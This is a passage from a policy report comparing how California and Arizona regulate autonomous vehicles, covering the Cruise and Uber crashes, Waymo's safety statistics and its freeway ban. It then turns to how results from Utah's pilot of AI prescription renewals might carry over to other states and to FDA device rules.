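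The DMV found out about the dragging because two agencies had separate access to information about the crash and talked to each other. The staged permits did not help, since Cruise had already passed every stage, and disengagement reports did not cover its commercial service. Federal crash reports might have revealed the dragging, but Cruise had left it out of those too. Relying on the agencies to talk was a fragile safeguard, because an official at one had to mention a detail that the other had missed.

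A pilot can reduce this dependence by requiring the company to send the original records within a fixed time after every serious event, before it presents its own explanation. For a car, these would be the complete video and software logs from well before the crash until someone moves the vehicle. For a prescribing AI, they would be the whole conversation with the patient, the records the AI retrieved and any later messages.

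### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted the largest revision of its rules since 2018. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before deployment. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which California had previously excluded from the staged permits, need 500,000 miles in each phase, of which only 100,000 must be in California.

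The safety case has to address at least 14 subjects, according to Covington, including what happens when a part fails and when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. The Cruise car's attempt to pull over belongs mostly to the second category, so a count of broken parts would not include it.

A company has to describe how its evidence supports the safety case, but it doesn't have to submit all of the evidence. The DMV explained that the material can be highly technical and very long. The DMV may hire outside experts to review a case and can ask for more information. It also dropped a proposal that would have made companies submit a modified safety case within 10 business days of a change. These concessions make the process manageable, but they leave officials relying on the company's summary unless they know what else to ask for. The DMV could reduce this reliance by choosing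 a few claims in each safety case at random and demanding the full evidence for them.

New regular reports replace the disengagement count:

| Report | What triggers it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction leads a human driver to take over | Testing and deployment with a driver |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless testing and deployment |
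| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Crash | Same definition as the federal reporting order | Testing and deployment |
| Miles traveled | None, since the company reports its total | Testing and deployment |

Immobilizations were an obvious gap in reporting. During a San Francisco blackout on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were once on hold for 53 minutes. The California State Assembly says the DMV had known of immobilizations only through social media and the news. Companies must now report how long a car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. The last detail matters because cars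 that share software can fail at the same time, which human drivers rarely do.

Hard braking is a useful near miss to count because many crashes involving self-driving cars are rear-end collisions. But companies have to report it only during testing, so California will stop receiving this data when a service begins to grow. This repeats a flaw of the disengagement reports. Companies must now keep reporting mileage in commercial service, which supplies the denominator for crash rates that the federal crash data lack.

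Since July 1, 2026, police have also been able to issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the manufacturer when a driverless car allegedly commits a traffic violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger to others.

The California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no set penalty and that police do not have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore depends on the company to pass on evidence against itself, which is surprising after the Cruise case. Police could fix this by sending every notice directly to the DMV.

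The DMV can now restrict a company without shutting it down, which is probably the most important change. It can limit the size of the company's fleet or the places, hours, speeds and weather in which its cars drive, and it can require a human in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem.

### Waymo on the freeways

The DMV used these powers in November 2026. A year earlier, Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It later identified at least 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway sections closed for construction, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Six happened in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Federal regulators said the software could miss closure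 signs or prioritize avoiding other hazards.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall in June and resumed the rides later in the year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV also imposed restrictions after the May incidents. But on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

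On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) says the order covers both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted its freeway service in other states.

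Service on city streets continues, and so does freeway testing with a specialist in the car. This is a large improvement on 2023, when the DMV had to choose between a voluntary arrangement and a suspension. Because a narrow restriction disrupts passengers and the company less, officials can act earlier and on weaker evidence, and in this case they acted before anyone was hurt.

The case also shows that the new reports can miss a car that drives into a closed lane. If the car drives in smoothly, there is no crash or immobilization to report. The company may not classify the mistake as a system failure, and it doesn't have to report hard braking by cars in commercial service. A notice of noncompliance would record the event only if an officer saw it. California should therefore require companies to report any entry into a closed road, even if it causes no harm.

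The incidents recurred after a recall, so the test of the first fix was evidently too weak. Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before freeway service resumes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has given no timetable (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

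The relevant measure is how many closures the cars have met, as with Nolla's hard stops. More freeway miles would be poor proof, since Waymo's cars had already driven on California freeways for years before the public rides began. Waymo can stage more closures on a test track, with missing cones, unusual signs and distracting traffic. Even if the cars avoided 300 closures without a mistake, their failure rate could still be about 1 percent. That is high for a fleet that meets closures every night, so the DMV might want several thousand tests, most of them simulated.

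### What 50,000 miles can show

Mileage thresholds are a similarly weak test of injury risk. US police record roughly one injury crash for every 2 million miles of driving. If a vehicle's injury-crash rate per mile is *r*, the chance of driving *m* miles without an injury crash is about

e^(−*mr*)

An average human driver would therefore have a 97.5 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without one, and software ten times as dangerous would still have a 78 percent chance.

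After a clean record of *m* miles, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the injury-crash rate at 3/*m*:

| Miles without an injury crash | Highest rate reasonably compatible with the record | Compared with the average human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 per 17,000 miles | 120 times as high |
| 500,000 | 1 per 167,000 miles | 12 times as high |
| 1 million | 1 per 333,000 miles | 6 times as high |
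| 6 million | 1 per 2 million miles | Equal |

The human figure is a national average that includes safe freeway miles and leaves out injuries police never recorded. Even if the true rate on city streets were five times as high, 50,000 miles without an injury could not rule out that the software is 24 times as dangerous as human drivers. Deaths are much rarer, about one per 80 million miles, so ruling out a worse-than-human death rate would take about 240 million miles without a death.

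The first 50,000 miles provide even less evidence about injuries in driverless operation, because a safety driver is there to prevent them. Only the second phase tests the car without a safety driver.

The threshold is better at exposing common faults. If a fault appears on average every 5,000 miles, a company will almost certainly encounter it within 50,000. If the average is 50,000 miles, the chance is 63 percent. Very rare faults will usually stay hidden. In October 2021, a driverless test car from another company, Pony.ai, hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to a rare combination of errors involving tiny rounding differences. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, and Pony.ai fixed the code.

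A fixed threshold is also much easier for a large fleet to meet. A startup with five cars that each drive 100 miles a day needs 100 days to reach 50,000 miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 through September 2025, or about 61,000 a day, so its fleet could meet the threshold in less than a day. A company of that size could easily pass without driving in heavy rain, near a school at dismissal or through road construction.

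The DMV could require specific driving situations as well as miles, such as 500 unprotected left turns across traffic, 200 encounters with emergency vehicles and 100 construction zones. A company could meet some of these requirements on a test track. A prescribing pilot could likewise require a minimum number of patients with kidney disease or a recent hospital stay, instead of counting 250 prescriptions of any kind.

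Raising the threshold to 6 million driverless miles would not solve the problem. A small company might never reach it, and a large fleet would have to expose many people to an unproven system before it qualified. A better approach is to use mileage to screen out bad systems, let the rest start small, and keep measuring injuries as the service grows. California should therefore ask for its best data after deployment, when there are enough miles to compare injury rates with those of human drivers, rather than mostly before deployment, as it did under the old rules.

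### The industry's objection

Companies have long complained that the staged permits delay useful services and require them to collect unnecessary data. They were largely right about the data. The DMV collected disengagement reports for years before concluding that the reports provided little information about safety. In response to comments, it also removed proposed requirements to explain the cause of every hard-braking event and to list all the local roads that heavy trucks would use.

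But the DMV was right to count disengagements, immobilizations and system failures separately. The industry overstated its case when it argued that they "all capture essentially the same scenario". A safety driver who takes over from failing software may keep traffic moving, while an empty car that stops in front of an ambulance can cause a death.

The evidence that staged permits cause delay is mixed. Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019) reported that companies had asked for new rules because California's restrictions had "forced" them to test elsewhere. That complaint concerned delivery vehicles that the state did not yet allow, so it is stronger evidence against a ban than against staged permits. The number of companies with permits to test with a driver has since fallen well below its peak, but some of them ran out of money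 or merged, and staged permits may have had little to do with the decline.

The strongest recent example is a large expansion of Waymo's service area, including San Diego and Sacramento, which needed approval from two regulators. The DMV approved it on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved it on August 14, 2026, after Waymo applied on January 28. Passengers in the new areas therefore waited almost nine months after the DMV had approved the driving itself, though about two of those months passed before Waymo applied to the Commission.

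Whether such a delay does harm depends on how safe the cars are. If they cause half as many injury crashes as human drivers, then at the national average crash rate, the delay leads to one extra injury crash for every 4 million miles that people drive because of it. If they cause twice as many, the delay prevents two injury crashes over the same distance. When California issued its first driverless permits, nobody knew which was closer to the truth, so a slow start was reasonable. The case for waiting weakens as a company builds a good record, so approvals for familiar roads and vehicles should get faster.

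The 2026 rules may slow some companies down. Covington says that a company needs a permit modification, with additional mileage and safety evidence, for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days the cars operate. Requiring new evidence makes sense before a company moves from city streets to freeways, but it seems excessive before a company adds a day of service.

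Not all companies oppose the staged permits. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, said the new rules provide regulatory clarity while maintaining oversight. Kodiak had good reason to welcome them, because heavy trucks previously could not get a permit. The California Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, have promised to challenge the rules in court.

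California could reduce the delay by merging the two state approvals into one, with a single application and deadline. The Cruise case is only a reason to keep several agencies investigating what goes wrong. The DMV learned the truth about the crash because another agency had its own information. Both agencies could still receive every crash record if only one issued the permits.

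## Arizona: driverless cars with few entry requirements

Arizona relies on self-certification instead of staged permits like California's. Driverless taxis reached the public around Phoenix years before they reached San Francisco, but the state's own rules produced very little evidence about them. In 2018 a test car with an inattentive operator killed a pedestrian.

### From an invitation to a statute

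In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order directing state agencies to support self-driving cars. According to DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West*, a company had to show that it could pay for damage, and an authorized person with a driver's license had to monitor each car and be able to direct it. That person did not have to sit in the car, and nobody had to apply for permission.

Uber took up the offer in December 2016. It had been testing cars in San Francisco without the permit California required, and the California DMV canceled the cars' registrations after one ran a red light. Ducey responded, "California may not want you, but we do." The same day, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required."

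Ducey's second order, on March 1, 2018, covered cars with nobody inside. The company had to send the state a written statement within 60 days of starting. In 2021 the legislature turned most of this order into law. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires a statement that the car meets federal standards, can obey traffic laws, has registration and insurance, and will reach a "minimal risk condition" if its software fails, usually by stopping safely. The company must also file a plan for how police should deal with the car. It does not have to submit test miles, a safety case or any performance data.

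The state's power to intervene is narrow. Under the enforcement section in Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025), the transportation department can request information if it has evidence that a car is "likely not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people. A car that drives into a closed lane may have nothing mechanically wrong with it. A court might read the quoted phrase broadly because the section also mentions adjustments to the driving software, but a company could dispute that reading.

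Companies that test with a safety driver now fill in a short form affirming that they follow the law, and the Arizona Department of Transportation promises to contact them within 24 to 48 hours. A 2026 bill would require every car to carry someone who could take over (LegiPlex, 2026), which would end driverless taxis in the state. In July 2026 the statute still allowed cars to drive with nobody inside.

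### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

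| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still and then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
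| 1.2 | It finds a bicycle directly in its path, recognizes an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it could not recognize that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

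Uber had limited the car's emergency braking too. To avoid sudden stops for false alarms, the software waited one second before acting in an emergency. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would just reduce the impact. Uber also had Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

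That left the operator as the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This complacency is closely related to the automation bias that can affect physicians who review AI renewals.

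Uber had made this more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. Experts would review the applications. When the NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash, Arizona had not changed its requirements.

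### What Arizona knew before the crash

Arizona had collected almost no evidence of its own. Uber had not filed an application or a statement, because the 2015 order required neither and the 2018 order exempted cars with someone inside. Officials had no routine way to learn that Uber had removed the second employee or that Volvo's emergency braking was off.

They would not have seen the danger from a count of crashes either. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. Its fleet had also driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. These reassuring figures were little help in predicting what would happen if someone crossed the road at night while the operator was looking at her phone.

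A permit might not have prevented the crash. Uber obtained one from California in 2017, and San Francisco was among its test sites at the time. California required companies to train their operators, and Uber had a three-week course. A regulator could have found the weakness only by asking how Uber checked that trained operators were still watching the road, and then demanding the results.

### The case for letting companies start

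Defenders of Arizona's approach usually argue that people learn most about a new technology by using it. In *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane*, a Goldwater Institute paper, Norman (2025) argues for "permissionless innovation", under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify doing so. Norman counts 13 companies that had registered to test or operate in Arizona. In California, getting from a proposal to the road had taken more than two years because several agencies had to agree.

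Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020, nearly three years before California let it charge for them in August 2023. By September 2024, according to Norman, Waymo had covered more than 20 million miles in the Phoenix area. Waymo now reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 1.95 for human drivers. At those rates, the 20 million miles would have led to about 28 fewer injury crashes if each mile replaced one driven by a person.

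Those miles are also evidence. Real traffic includes situations that nobody thought to simulate, and measuring how often rare injuries happen takes far more miles than California's 50,000-mile thresholds require.

A state that required strong evidence before allowing any driverless service would have lost some of these benefits. But Arizona could have gained them without accepting Uber's practices. Uber was testing with an operator, and requiring companies to monitor their operators would probably have delayed Waymo's driverless service very little.

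Arizona's lead in mileage was also temporary. Of the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo reports through June 2026, 92.1 million were in Phoenix and 149.5 million in California. California's permit requirements delayed driverless driving there but did not prevent it. Still, Waymo improved its software on Phoenix roads for years before it expanded in California, so California may have benefited from Arizona allowing the cars first.

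### What the Waymo studies found

Waymo's own researchers wrote much of the published research on its safety. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Other studies use insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of one by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Injury claims were 92 percent less frequent than for human drivers, and property-damage claims were 88 percent less frequent. Because the study used liability claims, it mostly leaves out crashes that other drivers caused.

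The best independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

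| Study | Written by | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (2025) | Waymo researchers | 56.7 million in four cities | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes | 39% to 99% |
| IIHS | Independent researchers | About 50 million in the same four cities | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | 60% to 76% |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | The company | 271.3 million in those cities and Atlanta | 82% fewer injury crashes | 79% to 85% |
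| Waymo, through June 2026 | The company | The same | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes | 85% to 99% |

The last three intervals are rough calculations from crash counts. They account for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark, which are harder to estimate.

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police records in the cities where it operates. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to allow for crashes that police never record. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 percent to about 74 percent, which is still large. The serious-injury benchmark has no such adjustment, so it may understate Waymo's advantage.

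IIHS judged that only 22 percent of 736 reported Waymo crashes were serious enough for a person to report to the police, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. The researchers then limited the count to driverless operation, which left 64 crashes. A slightly lower threshold for seriousness would have raised Waymo's crash rate.

Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix. IIHS found the opposite pattern, with 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the differences between cities may reflect inconsistencies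 in which crashes count as police-reportable.

### Serious injuries and deaths

Serious-injury rates became measurable because Waymo's cars drove so many miles. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles. Human drivers would have had only one or two over the 7.1 million miles of the 2024 study, so even zero crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 3.

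Deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put the cars into use.

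Waymo has now driven about that far. Quartz (2026) put its total at over 220 million miles through March, and at roughly 50 million more a quarter, it should have passed 275 million during the summer. But Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him.

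Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but the human death rate includes such crashes, so a fair comparison has to count them. At the human rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles. Two deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from far below the human rate to about twice the human rate. With two deaths, a fleet would need about 580 million miles to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. At its recent pace, Waymo could pass around the end of 2027 if no one else dies.

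The large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, because many of the same mistakes cause both injuries and deaths. This inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that caused unusually deadly crashes. It also doesn't extend to freeways, because speeds are higher there and Waymo's benchmark excludes them.

### Faults that the averages missed

A low crash rate can hide a specific, repeated mistake. In October 2025 federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall of about 3,000 cars in December, but the district recorded more illegal passes after the update.

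These passes injured nobody, so the injury statistics don't include them. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many times each group encountered one. Still, a driver who gets a ticket may stop doing it, while a fault in shared software can recur in every car until the company fixes it.

Something similar had happened in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Their software wrongly predicted how the truck would move while a tow truck pulled it at an angle. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. The crashes exposed a fault that the whole fleet shared, although two minor crashes would barely change a crash rate averaged over millions of miles.

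Federal recalls and a school district's cameras revealed these problems. Arizona's statute does not require companies to report either kind of event to the state.

### Comparing the two states

| Evidence | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing with an operator | Application that the DMV reviews | Nothing in 2018, a short form now |
| Operators taking over | Annual reports until 2026, system failures since then | No state requirement |
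| Driverless miles | Required in testing, and since 2026 in commercial service | Companies choose whether to publish them |
| Crashes | Reports to the state and to federal regulators | Federal reports and ordinary police records |
| Injury rates compared with human drivers | Companies choose whether to publish them | Companies choose whether to publish them |

Arizona's rules produced early experience but almost no records. California's produced far more, though some, especially the disengagement reports, were not very useful. The most valuable evidence, injury rates over a long distance, exists mainly because Waymo chose to publish its mileage and crash data, which it says it is "voluntarily sharing". Even the independent IIHS study depended on mileage figures that Arizona did not require.

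A company with a poor record has a reason to keep its mileage private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* partly gets around this by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If a company's software is especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, for example, those will make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The method works for every company that files federal crash reports, but it can't show whether a company crashes more often than human drivers overall.

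Arizona's rules admitted both Uber, which had no safety division, and Waymo, which published detailed safety research. Waymo's good results show that its cars are relatively safe, but they do not show that a state can safely let any company start without a review.

Arizona may also find it harder to stop a company today than it did in 2018. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Under the current statute, before the department can restrict a car for safety reasons, it generally has to ask for information, consider the response, announce its intention and give the company time to certify a fix. If the company certifies a fix after a suspension, the department must lift the suspension. These steps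 protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they could take weeks while the cars keep driving. California, by contrast, barred Waymo from its freeways within a week of the November 2026 incidents.

The worst cases in the two states, Herzberg's death in Arizona and Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian in California, are a poor basis for comparing them because the companies chose where to drive. Uber moved its cars to Arizona after California enforced its permit rule, so its fatal crash happened in Arizona partly because of California's rules. If Arizona had been equally strict, Uber might have reformed its testing or moved to a third state.

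Waymo's record does not allow a clean comparison of the two states either. The company developed its software in both, so what it learned in Phoenix affected how its cars drove in San Francisco. The roads also differ. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes by human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

Arizona could fill most of the gaps in its evidence without adopting California's permits. It could let companies start as quickly as they do now but require monthly reports of miles, crashes, traffic violations and failed checks on operators. Waymo already publishes much of this, so complying would cost it little. The requirement would mainly affect companies that publish nothing, which are the ones the state knows least about.

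## Using one state's results in other states and in federal rules

Waymo's safety results differed from city to city, and a prescribing AI's results could also differ outside Utah. Before relying on Utah's findings, another state has to work out which of them depend on conditions in Utah.

### A procedure for transfer

Officials in the second state can start from the exact claim that the first pilot supported. They then list what made it true: the patients, the ordinary care the AI was compared with, the drug-history databases it could search, pharmacists' powers, malpractice law and the staff who supervised it. For each item, they ask whether their own state differs, whether the difference could change the result, and in which direction. The answers lead to one of three decisions:

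| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Adopt the result | No difference could plausibly push the AI past the margin |
| Run a smaller local test | A few known differences could do so, and a few hundred local cases would reveal it |
| Start again | The task or the software is new, or the first state never measured the outcome that matters |

The worst-supported item should determine the decision. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes such a "weakest-link" rule for test environments in general, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. Averaging the items would be a mistake, because having patients who closely resemble Utah's cannot make up for a drug history the AI cannot access.

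Federal regulators already apply a similar check to medical devices. The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that a study has to be relevant to American patients in its demographics, standard of care and practice of medicine, wherever it took place.

### From Utah to Texas

Texas is a useful example because it has its own AI sandbox and differs from Utah in ways that matter for renewals.

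| Condition | Utah | Texas | Possible effect in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Young population, fairly well insured | About one in six has no health insurance, roughly twice Utah's share, and more than a quarter speak Spanish at home | More unchecked conditions and more misunderstood questions |
| Pharmacists' emergency refills | 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed | Usually 72 hours | Greater benefit from fast renewals |
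| Drug history | Surescripts | Surescripts, which would not show drugs bought in Mexico | More missed drugs near the border |
| Malpractice | Cap of $450,000 on non-economic damages | Cap of $250,000 against a physician | Slightly weaker reason to be careful |
| Supervision | AI office and the licensing division | A state technology agency runs the sandbox | Depends on who supplies the medical expertise |

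These differences could make the AI both more useful and riskier in Texas. A Texan who runs out of pills on a Friday has less to fall back on than a Utahn, so the AI could prevent more gaps in treatment, but it would also see more patients whom no doctor has examined recently. Texas could largely remove the difference in malpractice law by requiring companies to carry the same insurance as in Utah, but it has no similarly simple fix for incomplete drug histories.

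After a brief trial run, Texas could accept Utah's results on identity checks and on sending prescriptions to pharmacies. Utah does not yet have a result on autonomous renewals, so for now Texas would have to start with full physician review.

Suppose outside physicians with full charts later review the AI's renewals in Utah and find that 1 percent are unsafe. Suppose also that Texas would accept that rate but not 3 percent. Texas could have physicians review 300 local renewals in the same way and pass the AI if they find at most four unsafe ones. An AI with a 1 percent unsafe rate would pass about 82 percent of the time, and one with a 3 percent rate would pass about 5 percent of the time.

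The test can be small because it only has to detect a large deterioration. Texas should draw many of the 300 cases from groups that Utah's pilot barely covered, such as uninsured patients and people who answer in Spanish, and set a limit for each large group. Reweighting Utah's figures to match Texas's population would be cheaper, but Allcott's energy trials showed that such adjustments can be far off.

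### Whether governments use such evidence

Pilots are useful only if officials act on the results, and they often don't. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials in 30 US cities. A team of behavioral scientists had helped the cities redesign letters and emails, for instance to get more people to pay their bills on time. The cities adopted the new versions in only 27 percent of cases, even though these cost little, the evidence was local, and city staff had helped design them and had cleared the legal obstacles in advance.

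The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted a version. They adopted 30 percent of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25 percent of those with a negative estimated effect. Of the 15 staff members who recalled the results, 14 had them right, so forgetting wasn't the main problem.

Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 cases where they did, but in only 6 of the 52 where the trial had created a new message. Researchers and practitioners had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organizational inertia. Rewording a letter that goes out every month is easy, but someone has to take charge of sending a new one. City employees said making adoption a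 priority for their leaders would help most, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

A law on AI prescribing is a much bigger decision than a letter, so the 27 percent figure is not a forecast. The finding about inertia still suggests that a pilot inside a clinic's existing refill queue is more likely to last than one on a separate website. Unlike the letters, prescribing pilots have a company that profits from adoption, so the greater danger may be that a service with poor results continues because patients use it and its owner lobbies for it.

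Research on how policies spread among states is slightly more encouraging. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) found that states tended to copy children's health insurance policies from states that had succeeded in covering more poor children. But DellaVigna and Kim's *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), which covers more than 700 policies, found that since about 2000 political alignment has become a much better predictor of which states copy each other. A good result from Utah may therefore persuade Idaho, another Republican state, more easily than Democratic Oregon, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

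Other states began considering AI prescribing laws before Utah had any results on autonomous renewals. By July 2026, lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states had introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Many of the bills followed a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI.

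### When prescribing software is a medical device

A state that adopts Utah's approach also takes on its unresolved federal question. Congress excluded some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind anyone, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
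- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms or a laboratory result.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently.

Software that fails any of these conditions doesn't qualify for the exclusion. Doctronic's AI has a plausible case while a physician approves each renewal, if the physician can see why the AI recommends it. It no longer has that case after the stage gate at which Utah lets it renew drugs alone, because there is no professional's judgment left to support. The FDA also regards software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device. If Nolla's AI examines photographs of a patient's skin, it fails the first condition as well.

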